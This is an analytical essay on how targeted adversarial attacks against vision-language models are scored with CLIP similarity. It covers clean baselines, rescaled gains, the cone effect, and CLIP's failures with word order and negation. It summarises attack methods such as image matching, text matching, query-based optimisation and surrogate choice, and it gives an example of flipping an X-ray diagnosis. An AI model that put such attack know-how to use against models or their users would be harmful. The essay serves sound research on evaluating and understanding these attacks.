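Human raters could judge these responses, but not at the scale of the experiments. Zhao and colleagues tested their attacks on surrogates with 50,000 clean images, and their query-based attack has to score about 800 responses per image. They contrast their evaluation, which they call "free of human labor", with that of earlier attacks on captioners and question-answering models.

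The query-based attack also needs a score that changes gradually. With exact matching, almost every noisy version of the image would score zero, so the attacker wouldn't learn how to change the image. Cosine similarity can rise even when the output moves only slightly from "chair" towards "car".

CLIP's weights are public and fixed, so anyone can reproduce a score. Many attackers already use CLIP as a surrogate, so its text encoder is a convenient choice for scoring. Neither reason is evidence that the scores agree with human judgement.

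### CLIPScore and its agreement with human raters

The name and much of the credibility of "CLIP score" come from a measure of caption quality by Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*. Earlier measures needed reference captions written by people. CLIPScore compares the caption directly with the image:

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Here c and v are the ViT-B/32 embeddings of the caption and the image. The cosines generally ranged from about 0 to 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 stretches them to roughly 0 to 1, so a cosine of 0.30 becomes 0.75. The team recommends putting "A photo depicts" before each caption, which slightly improved agreement with human ratings. On one consumer graphics card, the method scored about 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute.

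Hessel and colleagues tested the measure against three collections of human judgements. In Flickr8K-Expert, three experts rated each of 5,664 image-caption pairs from 1 to 4. Flickr8K-CF contains 145,000 yes-or-no judgements by crowd workers, and Composite contains ratings for captions from three sets of photographs. The table gives Kendall's τ multiplied by 100. Kendall's τ reflects how often two rankings put a pair of captions in the same order. On the table's scale, 100 means complete agreement and 0 means no relation.

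| Measure | Flickr8K-Expert | Flickr8K-CF | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 30.8 | 16.9 | 30.6 |
| CIDEr | 43.9 | 24.6 | 37.7 |
| CLIPScore | 51.2 | 34.4 | 53.8 |
| RefCLIPScore | 53.0 | 36.4 | 55.4 |

CLIPScore agreed with the raters better than BLEU-4 and CIDEr in all three collections, even though those measures used several human captions per image. To check that CLIP had not just memorised web images, the team also collected 250 of their own unpublished photographs and had two systems caption them. CLIPScore gave the higher score to the caption that most raters preferred in 86% of cases, while always choosing the shorter caption would have matched the raters' preference in 72%.

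Later work supports CLIPScore's advantage over measures that count matching words, such as BLEU. *VCRScore* (2025) reports rank correlations with human ratings of 0.506 and 0.652 for CLIPScore on two data sets, compared with 0.174 and 0.218 for BLEU. However, *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Image and Video Captioning Evaluation* (2023) introduced a measure of the same kind that agreed with human ratings more closely than CLIPScore.

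CLIPScore did badly on news photographs, where 95% of the captions contain a name. Raters saw two machine-written captions and chose the one closer to the published caption. BLEU-4 matched their choice in 91% of cases and CLIPScore in only 65%, not far above the 50% from guessing. The comparison favours BLEU-4, which scores captions against the published one, but it also shows that a picture alone is often not enough to determine which name belongs in its caption.

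### From image and caption to two texts

CLIPScore compares an image with a text, so its success doesn't establish that CLIP can compare two texts. The closest precedent in the same paper is RefCLIPScore, which adds human reference captions r₁, r₂ and so on:

RefCLIPScore = harmonic mean of CLIPScore(c, v) and max(cos(c, r₁), cos(c, r₂), …, 0)

The harmonic mean of a and b is 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either number is low. If CLIPScore is 0.75 and the highest cosine similarity to a reference is 0.80, their harmonic mean is 0.77. If that similarity is 0.40 instead, the mean falls to 0.52.

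The second term of RefCLIPScore is almost the same as target similarity, with human captions in place of the target text. But RefCLIPScore also uses the image, and it takes the best match among several references, whereas an attack usually has one target text. Adding the text term raised agreement with raters by about two points in each collection. This suggests that the text comparison contains useful information, but it doesn't show how well the comparison would work alone.

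One reason for caution is that CLIP's training never compares two texts. Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross the Gap* that two texts can therefore be equally close to an image without being close to each other. Suppose two captions each have a cosine of 0.313 with the same image, the average for Zhao and colleagues' generated pictures. Each caption is then about 72° from the image, so the two could coincide or lie on opposite sides of it, 144° apart, with a cosine of −0.80. In practice, Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine, even between two texts.

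Mistretta and colleagues tested how much this freedom matters. They took one human caption of a photograph and used CLIP to search a data set for the other captions of the same photograph. They scored the search by mean average precision, which is 100 if all the right captions come first. Across three data sets, the average score was 37.7 for ViT-B/32 and 38.2 for ViT-L/14.

They then replaced the query caption's embedding with one from the image encoder. They made it by adjusting a few artificial image patches until the encoder's output was close to the caption's embedding. The search now compared an image embedding with texts, as in CLIP's training, and the averages rose to 40.6 and 41.3. The new embedding came only from the original caption, so it could not contain extra information about the photograph.

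The gain is consistent but small. The low scores are hard to interpret because these data sets contain many similar scenes, so a caption for one photograph may be a good paraphrase of a caption for another. *IsoCLIP* (2026) also traces CLIP's weakness at comparing images with images, or text with text, to its training objective.

Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reject this diagnosis for images. An image's similarity to one text doesn't determine its position, but its similarities to d suitable texts do, where d is the number of entries in an embedding. The similarities between images then follow. Their experiments also found similar supposed symptoms of misalignment in vision encoders trained only on images.

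The algebra also works with images and texts exchanged, although Herzog and Wang tested only images, so CLIP's text-to-text similarities are not arbitrary by-products of training. They could still differ from people's judgments of which sentences mean the same thing, and only human ratings can show whether they do.

### Direct tests against human judgement

Kasai and colleagues ran a test that comes close to target similarity. They rated captions of 500 MS-COCO photographs for precision (whether the caption is accurate) and recall (whether it covers the important content), each from 1 to 5, with small deductions for faults such as poor grammar. Then they took the image out of RefCLIPScore. What remained was the highest cosine between the caption and any of four human captions. These are the correlations with the raters' scores for machine-written captions:

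| Measure | Precision | Recall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| CIDEr | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| CLIP, text against text | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| RefCLIPScore | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Text-to-text CLIP was better overall than BLEU and CIDEr, and it correlated more strongly with precision than any other measure tested. For recall, it was no better than the word counts. It therefore seems more useful for detecting errors in a response than for detecting omissions. In the Porsche example, it might not detect that the make and model are missing.

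A correlation of 0.41 is only moderate, but the task was hard because every caption was an attempt to describe its photograph. Evaluating an attack also involves distinguishing unrelated subjects, such as sports cars and armchairs, which should be easier.

*On the Difference of BERT-style and CLIP-style Text Encoders* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a wider range of caption pairs. It compared CLIP with BERT and RoBERTa, two families of text encoders trained without images, on pairs of MS-COCO captions that people had rated for similarity. The rank correlations with those ratings, multiplied by 100, were 66.6 to 68.7 for CLIP and 67.5 to 70.2 for the text-only encoders. CLIP was slightly better at judging whether two captions described the same photograph, scoring 44.4 to 45.0 against 39.3 to 43.5. This second test is arguably closer to an attacker's goal, which is to make the victim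 model describe a different picture.

The outcome of such a test can depend on which of CLIP's features you compare. *Non-Contrastive Learning Meets Language-Image Pre-Training* (2022) found that CLIP-style models' features matched human ratings of sentence similarity better before the final projection into the shared space than after it. Target similarity uses the embedding after the projection.

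CLIP is clearly worse at comparing sentences in general than encoders designed to compare texts. In *Jina CLIP*, Koukounas, Mastrapas and colleagues (2024) report a rank correlation with human similarity ratings of 66.22 for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and 80.70 for their own dedicated text encoder. They attribute CLIP's weakness on text partly to its training on short captions. A brief answer to "what is the content of this image?" resembles such a caption, unlike a chatbot's answer of several paragraphs.

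All these tests used ordinary captions and sentences, not the responses of models under attack. They support using CLIP over BLEU or CIDEr for short descriptions, but they don't show that it is the best text encoder. A dedicated sentence encoder would take just as little compute and be just as repeatable, and some attack papers use one. *VIP* (2025), for example, uses three sentence encoders to compare captions from before and after an attack.

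Other papers use a language model's judgement alongside CLIP similarity or in place of it. *InstructTA* (2023) adopted target similarity from Zhao and colleagues but also asked GPT-4 whether the response and the target had the same meaning. *Beyond Random Starts* (November 2026), an attack paper, has a language model rate the similarity of two descriptions from 0 to 1 and instructs it to ignore minor differences in wording and detail.

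## How should a given score be read?

A target similarity of 0.54 does not by itself show whether an attack worked. *Chain of Attack* (2024), which introduced a transfer attack of the same name, gives the example of a similarity that rises from 40% to 45%. The response may have moved towards the target text, or it may only have moved away from the original description. The paper also writes cosines as percentages, which can mislead readers into taking 45% for a success rate or for the share of the target's meaning that the response contains.

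To interpret a score, you need to know what the victim would score with no attack (the floor), what it would score if the attack worked perfectly (the ceiling), and which CLIP encoder produced the number.

### The floor in the 2023 results

Zhao and colleagues tested six open VLMs, pairing each photograph with a randomly chosen, unrelated target text. The models and results are now dated, but they make a good worked example. The scores below are averages over the five CLIP text encoders, and the clean baseline is the score for the unaltered image.

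| Victim | Clean baseline | Image matching | Image matching plus queries | Rescaled gain, image matching | Rescaled gain, with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.755 | 0.846 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.743 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.476 | 0.791 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.542 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
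| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.614 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

With no attack, the responses already scored between 0.388 and 0.461. LLaVA's 0.400 under image matching is only 0.012 above the clean baseline, so it does not mean the attack moved the response 40% of the way to the target.

The last two columns are not in the paper. They show how much of the distance between the clean baseline and 1 the attack covered:

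rescaled gain = (attacked − clean) / (1 − clean)

For BLIP under image matching, this is (0.755 − 0.450) / (1 − 0.450) = 0.55. For LLaVA, it is 0.012 / 0.612 = 0.02. The calculation is only an illustration, since 1 is not a realistic ceiling, but it makes the victim models easier to compare. For example, with queries, BLIP-2 scored 0.024 higher than MiniGPT-4, but its baseline was also higher, and the rescaled gains are the same.

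Percentage improvements in the raw score can mislead for the same reason. *Chain of Attack* reports that its method beat the next best by 6.9% on ViECap, an image captioner, and by 7.5% on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA. Its score on ViECap was 0.823, against a clean baseline of 0.442, but its score on LLaVA was only 0.487, against a clean baseline of 0.446. The rescaled gains are 0.68 on ViECap and 0.07 on LLaVA.

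The 2023 result for LLaVA also depended on the surrogate. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*, kept the image-matching objective but used the victim's own type of vision encoder as the surrogate. LLaVA's score rose from 0.447 to 0.689.

The table leaves out the attack that matches the image directly to the target text, because its published scores for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical to three decimal places for all five encoders. The two models' scores differ in every other row, so this looks like a copying error, and neither model's row for this attack can be trusted. The paper's conclusion that image matching transfers better doesn't depend on these two rows, because text matching did worse than image matching on the other four victim models.

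### Why unrelated texts score well above zero

CLIP's text embeddings all lie within a narrow cone, so two unrelated texts can have a cosine well above zero. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call this the cone effect in *Mind the Gap*. They embedded 5,000 MS-COCO captions with a CLIP text encoder and compared every pair. The average cosine was 0.51 and the lowest was 0.01. If the embeddings pointed in all directions equally, the cosine between two unrelated texts would usually be within 0.1 of zero in a space of 512 dimensions.

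For example, take two caption embeddings, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The first entry represents something that all captions share, and the other two represent what each caption is about. The captions have no subject matter in common, but their cosine is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5. Subtracting the shared part leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0.

In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) found almost these proportions in real ViT-B/32 embeddings. The distance from the origin to the centre of the text embeddings is about 1.03 times their overall spread. If the individual parts of two captions are at right angles, the cosine between the captions' embeddings should be about 1.03² / (1.03² + 1²) = 0.51, the same as Liang and colleagues' average. The clean baselines in Zhao and colleagues' experiment ranged from 0.437 to 0.515 with ViT-B/32. The victims' responses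 to clean images were therefore about as similar to the target texts as two arbitrary captions are to each other.

Style may explain some of the shared part, because most captions are short descriptions of a visible scene, and CLIP can pick up on that as well as on the subject. Style can't explain all of it, because Liang and colleagues also found the cone effect in networks with random weights, even when the input was random noise. They proved that, under certain conditions, a randomly initialised layer with a common type of activation function is very likely to increase the cosine between two inputs.

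The floor varies by caption. Levi and Gilboa define a caption's conformity as its average cosine similarity with all the other captions in a collection. Captions on common themes have high conformity because their embeddings are closer to the centre, and unusual captions have low conformity. Levi and Gilboa suggest that this helps CLIP in training, where a common caption often fits several images in a batch but counts as correct for only one. Placing that caption near the centre would make CLIP's scores for different images less distinct, which would reduce the penalty.

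An attack could raise target similarity just by making the victim's descriptions more ordinary. A useful check is to compare each attacked response with the targets of other images as well as its own. If similarity averaged 0.50 with a response's own target and 0.49 with the others, only 0.01 of the score would be specific to the target.

One could also try to remove the shared part. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, do this with a standard technique called whitening. They subtract the mean embedding μ, rescale the result so that no direction dominates, and then scale each embedding back to length 1:

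z̃ = Σ^(−1/2) (z − μ)

Here z is the original embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the embedding's entries vary together. After whitening, the average cosine between unrelated texts should be near zero. But Yu and colleagues tested their method on tasks such as detecting unusual inputs, so their results don't show whether whitened cosines agree better with human judgements of how similar two sentences are. The ceiling also remains unknown after whitening.

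### Shuffled pairs

*MAA* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2025) measured the floor, the score for unrelated descriptions, in a different way. Its attack is untargeted, so it compared a model's response to an altered image with the model's responses to the clean version, and a lower similarity meant a stronger attack. To find the floor, it shuffled the responses to clean images so that each was compared with a response to a random image. The average similarity was 0.406 in one test and 0.441 in the other. The victim models were MiniGPT-4 and Llama 3.2.

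Under the new attack, the responses still had similarities of 0.793 and 0.821 to those for the clean images. They were much closer to the original descriptions than to random ones, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect was small. The attack may not account for all of the distance from 1, because these models can give different responses to the same image. A second set of responses to the clean images would have shown how much of the distance was ordinary variation.

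The shuffled baseline differs slightly from the clean baseline because it compares two texts from the same model, which share its typical phrasing, rather than a model's response and a caption written by a person. The clean baseline is more relevant for a targeted attack.

### Different encoders and different papers

In Zhao and colleagues' results, changing only the CLIP encoder from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14 lowered BLIP's clean baseline from 0.499 to 0.344. For LLaVA, a score of about 0.44 could mean no attack or a fairly effective one, depending on the encoder. Its clean baseline was 0.437 with ViT-B/32, while with ViT-L/14 the strongest attack raised its score from a clean baseline of 0.281 to 0.448.

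No fixed correction converts one encoder's scores to another's. RN50 scored BLIP's clean responses higher than RN101 did (0.472 against 0.456) but scored LLaVA's lower (0.383 against 0.436). In one of the shuffled tests in *MAA*, the floor ranged from 0.302 with ViT-L/14 to 0.631 with RN101. An average over five encoders is therefore comparable only with another average over the same five.

Even with the same encoders, a clean baseline from one paper may not apply to another. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) and Cao and colleagues both tested the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, with random MS-COCO captions as targets and almost the same question about the image. Their clean baselines were 0.291 and 0.430, respectively. In *SGHA-Attack*, image matching raised the score to 0.392, which is below Cao and colleagues' clean baseline.

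Response length may be part of the reason. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) compared 400 artificial captions of different lengths with one fixed image of random noise, and found that length affected CLIP's similarity scores. The size of the effect may differ when CLIP compares two texts instead of a text and an image. Settings that lengthen a model's responses could still change its clean baseline, so each experiment needs its own baseline.

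### What would a perfect attack score?

A cosine of 1 usually requires the victim to repeat the target text word for word. But even a victim that saw a real picture of the target would probably describe it in other words. A better ceiling is therefore the score of the victim's response to a real target image:

gain = (attacked − clean) / (real target − clean)

The real target image could be the photograph the caption describes or a picture generated from the caption. The victim model has to answer the same question about that image, and the same encoders have to score the answer.

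This matters most when the victim models write in different styles. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the target was "An astronaut riding a horse in the sky". MiniGPT-4 described an astronaut on a horse in the night sky, but added stars, a comet, a ring of light and a swirling psychedelic pattern. The attack clearly worked, but the extra details would probably lower the similarity to such a short target.

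Two later papers show the effect on a larger scale. Both also used GPT-4 to judge whether each response matched the target. The rescaled gains below again use 1 as the ceiling.

| Paper | Victim and attack | Clean baseline | Attacked score | Rescaled gain | Judged a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SGHA-Attack* | BLIP-2, text matching | 0.448 | 0.751 | 0.55 | 70.6% |
| *SGHA-Attack* | BLIP-2, the paper's own attack | 0.448 | 0.828 | 0.69 | 94.7% |
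| *SGHA-Attack* | MiniGPT-4, the paper's own attack | 0.315 | 0.637 | 0.47 | 95.6% |
| Cao and colleagues | InstructBLIP, the paper's own attack | 0.491 | 0.806 | 0.62 | 75.1% |
| Cao and colleagues | MiniGPT-4, the paper's own attack | 0.405 | 0.751 | 0.58 | 87.2% |

In both papers, MiniGPT-4 had a lower score than another victim model but a higher rate of judged success. Subtracting the clean baseline doesn't remove this mismatch, because MiniGPT-4's rescaled gains are also lower. The most likely explanation is that even successful responses from MiniGPT-4 have fairly low similarity to the target.

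Suppose responses to the real target images in *SGHA-Attack* had scored 0.85 for BLIP-2 and 0.65 for MiniGPT-4. With these invented ceilings, the paper's own attack would have gains of 0.95 and 0.96, in line with the judge's verdicts. A score of 0.64 could therefore be close to the best possible for one victim but show only partial success for another. Within a single victim, though, higher scores did go with more judged successes, as the two rows for BLIP-2 show.

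### What an average can hide

Most of these papers report only the mean similarity over all the images, and very different results can have the same mean. Here are three invented attacks on 100 images, each with a clean score of 0.45:

| Effect of the attack | Mean | Standard deviation | Responses that match the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 responses rise to 0.85, and 90 don't change | 0.49 | 0.12 | 10 |
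| All 100 responses rise to 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 responses rise to 0.85, and 80 fall to 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 20 |

A few successes could be enough for an attacker who can publish many images, so the first or third result may satisfy them. The second is useless to them because no response describes the target. LLaVA's rise from 0.388 to 0.400 in 2023 is equally ambiguous, since it could come from 3 complete successes in every 100 attempts, each scoring 0.4 higher, or from a tiny shift in every response.

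The standard deviation, which measures the spread of the scores, helps tell these cases apart. *I See Dead People* (2023), an attack paper that also uses CLIP to compare captions, reports it alongside each mean. But real scores vary from image to image even without an attack, so the change in each image's score is more informative. Counting the responses that pass a success threshold also separates the three cases, though someone has to choose the threshold.

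Published numbers can sometimes show that a rise in the mean score did not come only from successful attacks. In *SGHA-Attack*, text matching raised LLaVA-NeXT's mean score from 0.291 to 0.350, a gain of 0.059, but GPT-4 judged only 4.1% of the responses to match their targets. Even if each of those responses had gone from a similarity of 0 to 1, they would have added only 0.041 to the mean. The rest of the gain, at least 0.018, must have come from responses that GPT-4 did not accept as matches.

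## When does a high CLIP similarity fail to mean that the target was said?

In *SGHA-Attack*, part of the rise in mean similarity came from responses that GPT-4 did not accept as matches. Responses can move closer to the target text in CLIP's embedding space and still differ from it in meaning. One reason is that CLIP's embeddings hardly change after some edits that change a sentence's meaning, such as adding "no" or swapping the subject and object. Another is that an attack can raise the similarity directly, without producing the match in meaning that usually accompanies it.

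### The same words in a different arrangement

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) found in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* that CLIP can treat a caption as a bag of words, a finding that led Zhao and colleagues to match images with images. Their benchmark, ARO, has more than 50,000 cases in which an image comes with a correct caption and a rearranged one. For a picture of a horse eating grass, the captions are "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". In another case, the wrong caption swaps the adjectives describing a crouched cat and an open door. CLIP passes if the correct caption has the higher cosine similarity with the image, so guessing would give 50%. It scored 62% on attributes such as "crouched", 61% on verbs and 56% on spatial relations.

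Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute the weakness to CLIP's training task of finding the right text for each image. A training batch rarely contains a picture of grass eating a horse, so CLIP can find the right caption from the words "horse", "eating" and "grass" without using their order. When they shuffled the words of the captions in two standard collections, most models still matched captions and images almost as well as before. They also fine-tuned CLIP with rearranged captions as extra wrong answers. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) reports that this version, NegCLIP, scored 81% on ARO's relations, compared with 63% for the original.

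An earlier data set, Winoground, has 400 cases, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in different orders. The model has to match each caption to its image. According to *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (Tran and Rossetto, 2025), CLIP-style models do only slightly better than chance. Some of the cases also require common sense or knowledge of the world, so word order alone can't explain a low score.

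### Negation

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) introduced NegBench, a benchmark with 79,000 examples. In its multiple-choice part, a model has to choose the right description of an image from four, some of which deny that an object is present. On photographs from the VOC2007 collection, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description was affirmative, but only 3% of the time when it was a plain denial. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so CLIP systematically favours certain wrong answers. For a photograph of a dog, "This image does not include a dog" gets a high score because it mentions a dog.

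Larger CLIP models did no better, and neither did the newer SigLIP and AIMV2. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) found the same pattern on COCO photographs. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scored 69.1% when the right answer was affirmative, 39.3% when it combined an affirmation with a denial, and 6.8% when it was only a denial. A CLIP model trained on a different data set, LAION-2B, scored 24.8% overall, about the same as guessing.

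Pokhrel and colleagues raised that model's accuracy to 82.4% without retraining it. Their method splits "a kitchen with no toaster" into "a kitchen" and "a toaster", scores each part against the image, and lowers the total if there is strong evidence of a toaster. A similar method might work for comparing two texts, but in their experiments they compared texts with images.

ARO, Winoground and the multiple-choice questions in NegBench also compare texts with images, so a model's errors on them could come from the image encoder, the text encoder or a poor match between the two. Target similarity uses only the text encoder, so tests of that encoder alone are more relevant.

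### The text encoder alone

Alhamoud and colleagues also found that the text embeddings of "a dog" and "no dog" are often almost the same.

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, measured how much of a caption one can recover from its embedding. They trained a language model to reconstruct web captions from their embeddings, then tested it on 18,100 new prompts, most of them simple phrases about animals and people. It reproduced 13.2% of the prompts word for word from ViT-B/32 embeddings and 28.5% from ViT-L/14 embeddings. (These averages leave out prompts with numbers or negation.) With an encoder that the team had trained for the purpose, the figure was 92.9%, so a single embedding has room for the information. The table gives results for some types of prompt, with SBERT, a sentence encoder trained without images,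 for comparison:

| Example of the type of prompt | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | SBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an orange cat" | 38.2% | 81.8% | 91.8% |
| "an orange cat and a brown dog" | 17.8% | 23.6% | 32.8% |
| "a cat chasing a dog" | 6.6% | 37.2% | 48.8% |
| "a cat to the left of a dog" | 6.2% | 17.8% | 44.8% |
| "a cat that is not yawning" | 6.8% | 7.8% | 19.4% |
| "two cats" | 0.3% | 3.0% | 37.3% |
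| "two cats and four dogs" | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Requiring an exact match counts some harmless errors as failures. With CLIP embeddings, for example, "three shrimps" was reconstructed as "three of shrimp". Kamath and colleagues required an exact match because softer measures were too lenient. When "a reporter on top of a penguin" was reconstructed as "a penguin on top of a hill", the result scored 48 out of 100 on BLEU-4. A reconstruction that confused the numbers of rabbits and shrimps scored 0.91 out of 1 on BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's embeddings. Measures other than CLIP similarity can therefore overlook such errors too.

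A failed reconstruction doesn't prove that the information is missing from the embedding. Koishigarina and colleagues used a simpler task, predicting the colour of one object from the embedding of a text such as "blue cylinder and red cube". For each type of object, they trained a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the embedding's entries for each possible colour and picks the colour with the highest sum. It was right in 100% of cases, including combinations absent from its training, compared with 12% for guessing among the eight colours. Yet when CLIP had to choose between the right caption for an image and one with the colours swapped, it chose correctly only 50% to 56% of the time on the team's three data sets. They conclude that the image and text encoders both represent which colour belongs to which object, but that their representations aren't aligned.

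Target similarity may still fail to reflect the difference, because a classifier can concentrate on the few entries that distinguish two sentences, while cosine similarity uses the whole embedding. Suppose the embedding of "blue cylinder and red cube" is (1, 0.1) and that of "red cylinder and blue cube" is (1, −0.1). A classifier can separate them by the sign of the second entry, but their cosine similarity is 0.99/1.01 = 0.98. A control experiment in the same paper shows how little a classifier needs. The team trained encoders to register which colours were present but not which object had which colour, and a classifier on their text embeddings still reached 85%.

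Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*, tested the cosine between texts directly. Each of their 4,757 examples contains a description, a paraphrase in different words, and a wrong description that reuses most of the original's words:

- "A tractor and two boats beside the water"
- "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water"
- "A tractor and two boats far from the water"

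An encoder passes if the two correct captions are more similar to each other than either is to the wrong one. If the order of the three similarities were random, an encoder would pass a third of the time. People picked out the wrong caption in 93% to 98% of cases. The table shows how often four encoders passed. The larger CLIP, ViT-bigG/14, was trained on 2 billion image-text pairs. The last two columns are for sentence encoders trained without images.

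| Change in the wrong caption | CLIP (400 million pairs) | CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | All-MiniLM-L12 | Sentence-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects swapped | 19.7% | 29.8% | 18.8% | 47.4% |
| Two attributes swapped | 33.0% | 52.1% | 25.4% | 49.3% |
| Relation replaced | 38.6% | 53.5% | 70.4% | 75.3% |
| Attribute replaced | 59.1% | 72.8% | 73.9% | 75.4% |
| Object replaced | 83.7% | 90.4% | 95.2% | 91.0% |

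CLIP can usually distinguish captions that name different objects, such as a sports car and an armchair. But when two objects swap places in a caption, both CLIP models pass less often than a random ordering would, because shared wording raises similarity more than shared meaning does. More training data helped, but the pass rate for swapped objects stayed below one third. Replacing CLIP with a sentence encoder would help most with relations such as "beside" and "far from", but would not reliably help with swaps, where the small All-MiniLM does slightly worse than CLIP.

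### Wrong responses that may score high

An attacker might count the responses below as failures, but CLIP may place them close to the target. Some of the sentences come from the benchmarks above and the rest are invented.

| Target text | Victim's response | Error |
|---|---|---|
| "a woman pushing a man" | "a man pushing a woman" | Roles reversed |
| "the black jacket and the blue sky" | "the blue jacket and the black sky" | Colours swapped |
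| "a tractor and two boats beside the water" | "a tractor and two boats far from the water" | Wrong relation |
| "two cats and four dogs" | "four cats and two dogs" | Wrong numbers |
| "a construction site with no barriers" | "a construction site with barriers" | Opposite meaning |

These errors matter only once a response contains most of the target's content. If the victim model still describes an avocado armchair when the target is a Porsche, CLIP will not score the two descriptions as a match. But if an attack gets the right objects into the description and arranges them wrongly, it will look like a complete success.

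Attacks that match an image to the target text are especially likely to produce such half-right descriptions. CLIP barely distinguishes a correct caption from a rearranged one, so the gradient contains little information about who should be pushing whom. The attack can get the roles wrong, and target similarity can miss the mistake for much the same reason. The victim's language model may correct some errors, since it has learned that horses eat grass, not the other way round, but that doesn't help when both versions are plausible, as with the man and the woman.

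CLIP similarity is also hard to interpret when the target negates the correct answer. Suppose an X-ray shows pneumonia and the attacker wants the model to answer "The X-ray shows no evidence of pneumonia". The model's correct answer to the unaltered image, "The X-ray shows evidence of pneumonia", differs from the target by one word. The clean baseline would probably be very high, so even a perfect attack could raise the score only a little. A small gain could therefore mean either that the attack failed or that it reversed the diagnosis.

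### Correct responses that may score low

CLIP's text encoder can take only 76 tokens according to the original CLIP paper, or 77 according to Mistretta and colleagues, which is perhaps 50 or 60 words of English. Anyone who wants to score a longer response has to cut it off or shorten it.

Cutting off the end of a response can cause errors in both directions. A chatbot might spend its first 60 words on the paper, the pencil strokes and the shading before identifying the car as a Porsche 911. If the scoring program removes the end, that identification is lost. Another response might begin "At first glance, this looks like a hand drawn sketch of a Porsche 911" and explain two sentences later that it is really an armchair. The cut would then remove the correction and leave a near-perfect match.

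In their experiments on longer texts, Mistretta and colleagues used a language model to summarise each text before encoding it with CLIP. Researchers evaluating an attack could do the same, but the score would then depend on which details the summary kept. Asking the victim model for a one-sentence answer avoids this problem but tests a less natural use of the model.

Length can be a problem even within the limit, because CLIP learned from short captions and every accurate detail that isn't in the target can move the text's embedding away from the target's.

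A short, correct answer may score lower just because it uses different words. Tran and Rossetto took 190 search queries written for a video search competition, altered them, and compared how seven CLIP-style models ranked about a million video frames before and after the changes. Paraphrases and synonyms left very little overlap between the two rankings, and even adding a full stop changed the results. Reducing a query to its keywords changed the rankings more than shuffling those keywords afterward. One model that uses a large language model as its text encoder handled paraphrases better, but still not well.

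These results don't show how much a paraphrase lowers the cosine between two texts, because they come from rankings of images, and a small movement of the text embedding can reorder many similar frames. Still, queries that moved further in embedding space generally had larger changes in their rankings. Together with SugarCrepe++, this suggests that target similarity favours victim models that phrase things as the target does. Attack papers often take their targets from MS-COCO captions, which gives an advantage to captioning models that write in the same style.

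### Images that outscore real pictures of the target

Optimisation adds another kind of error to CLIP's own. The clearest example is in Zhao and colleagues' results for their surrogate models. The table shows the average similarity between images and target texts. BLIP, BLIP-2 and ALBEF can also compare images with texts.

| Surrogate | Unrelated photographs | Pictures generated from the target text | Photographs altered to match those pictures | Photographs altered to match the text |
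|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 | 0.094 | 0.261 | 0.239 | 0.576 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.142 | 0.313 | 0.302 | 0.570 |
| BLIP | 0.138 | 0.286 | 0.277 | 0.679 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.037 | 0.302 | 0.294 | 0.502 |
| ALBEF | 0.063 | 0.098 | 0.091 | 0.451 |

To a person, the images in the last column still look like the original photographs, which are unrelated to the target text, but every surrogate scores them much higher than pictures that show the target. With ViT-B/32, replacing an unrelated photograph with a generated picture of the target raises the similarity by 0.171, while altering the photograph to match the text raises it by 0.428. Above about 0.3, a higher score no longer means that the image shows the target better.

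The extra similarity was of little use against other models. Matching the text raised target similarity by only 0.009 for LLaVA and Img2Prompt and by 0.026 for MiniGPT-4, less than matching a generated picture did. Text matching raised UniDiffuser's score much more, by 0.254, but image matching still did better.

CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of its embedding space, which may explain how an altered photograph can score higher than a real picture of the target. Ordinary pictures of a Porsche stay in the image region, at some distance from the sentence about a Porsche. An optimiser can push an image's embedding out of that region and towards the text, where no natural picture would be. There is no reason to expect another model to interpret such an image as a Porsche.

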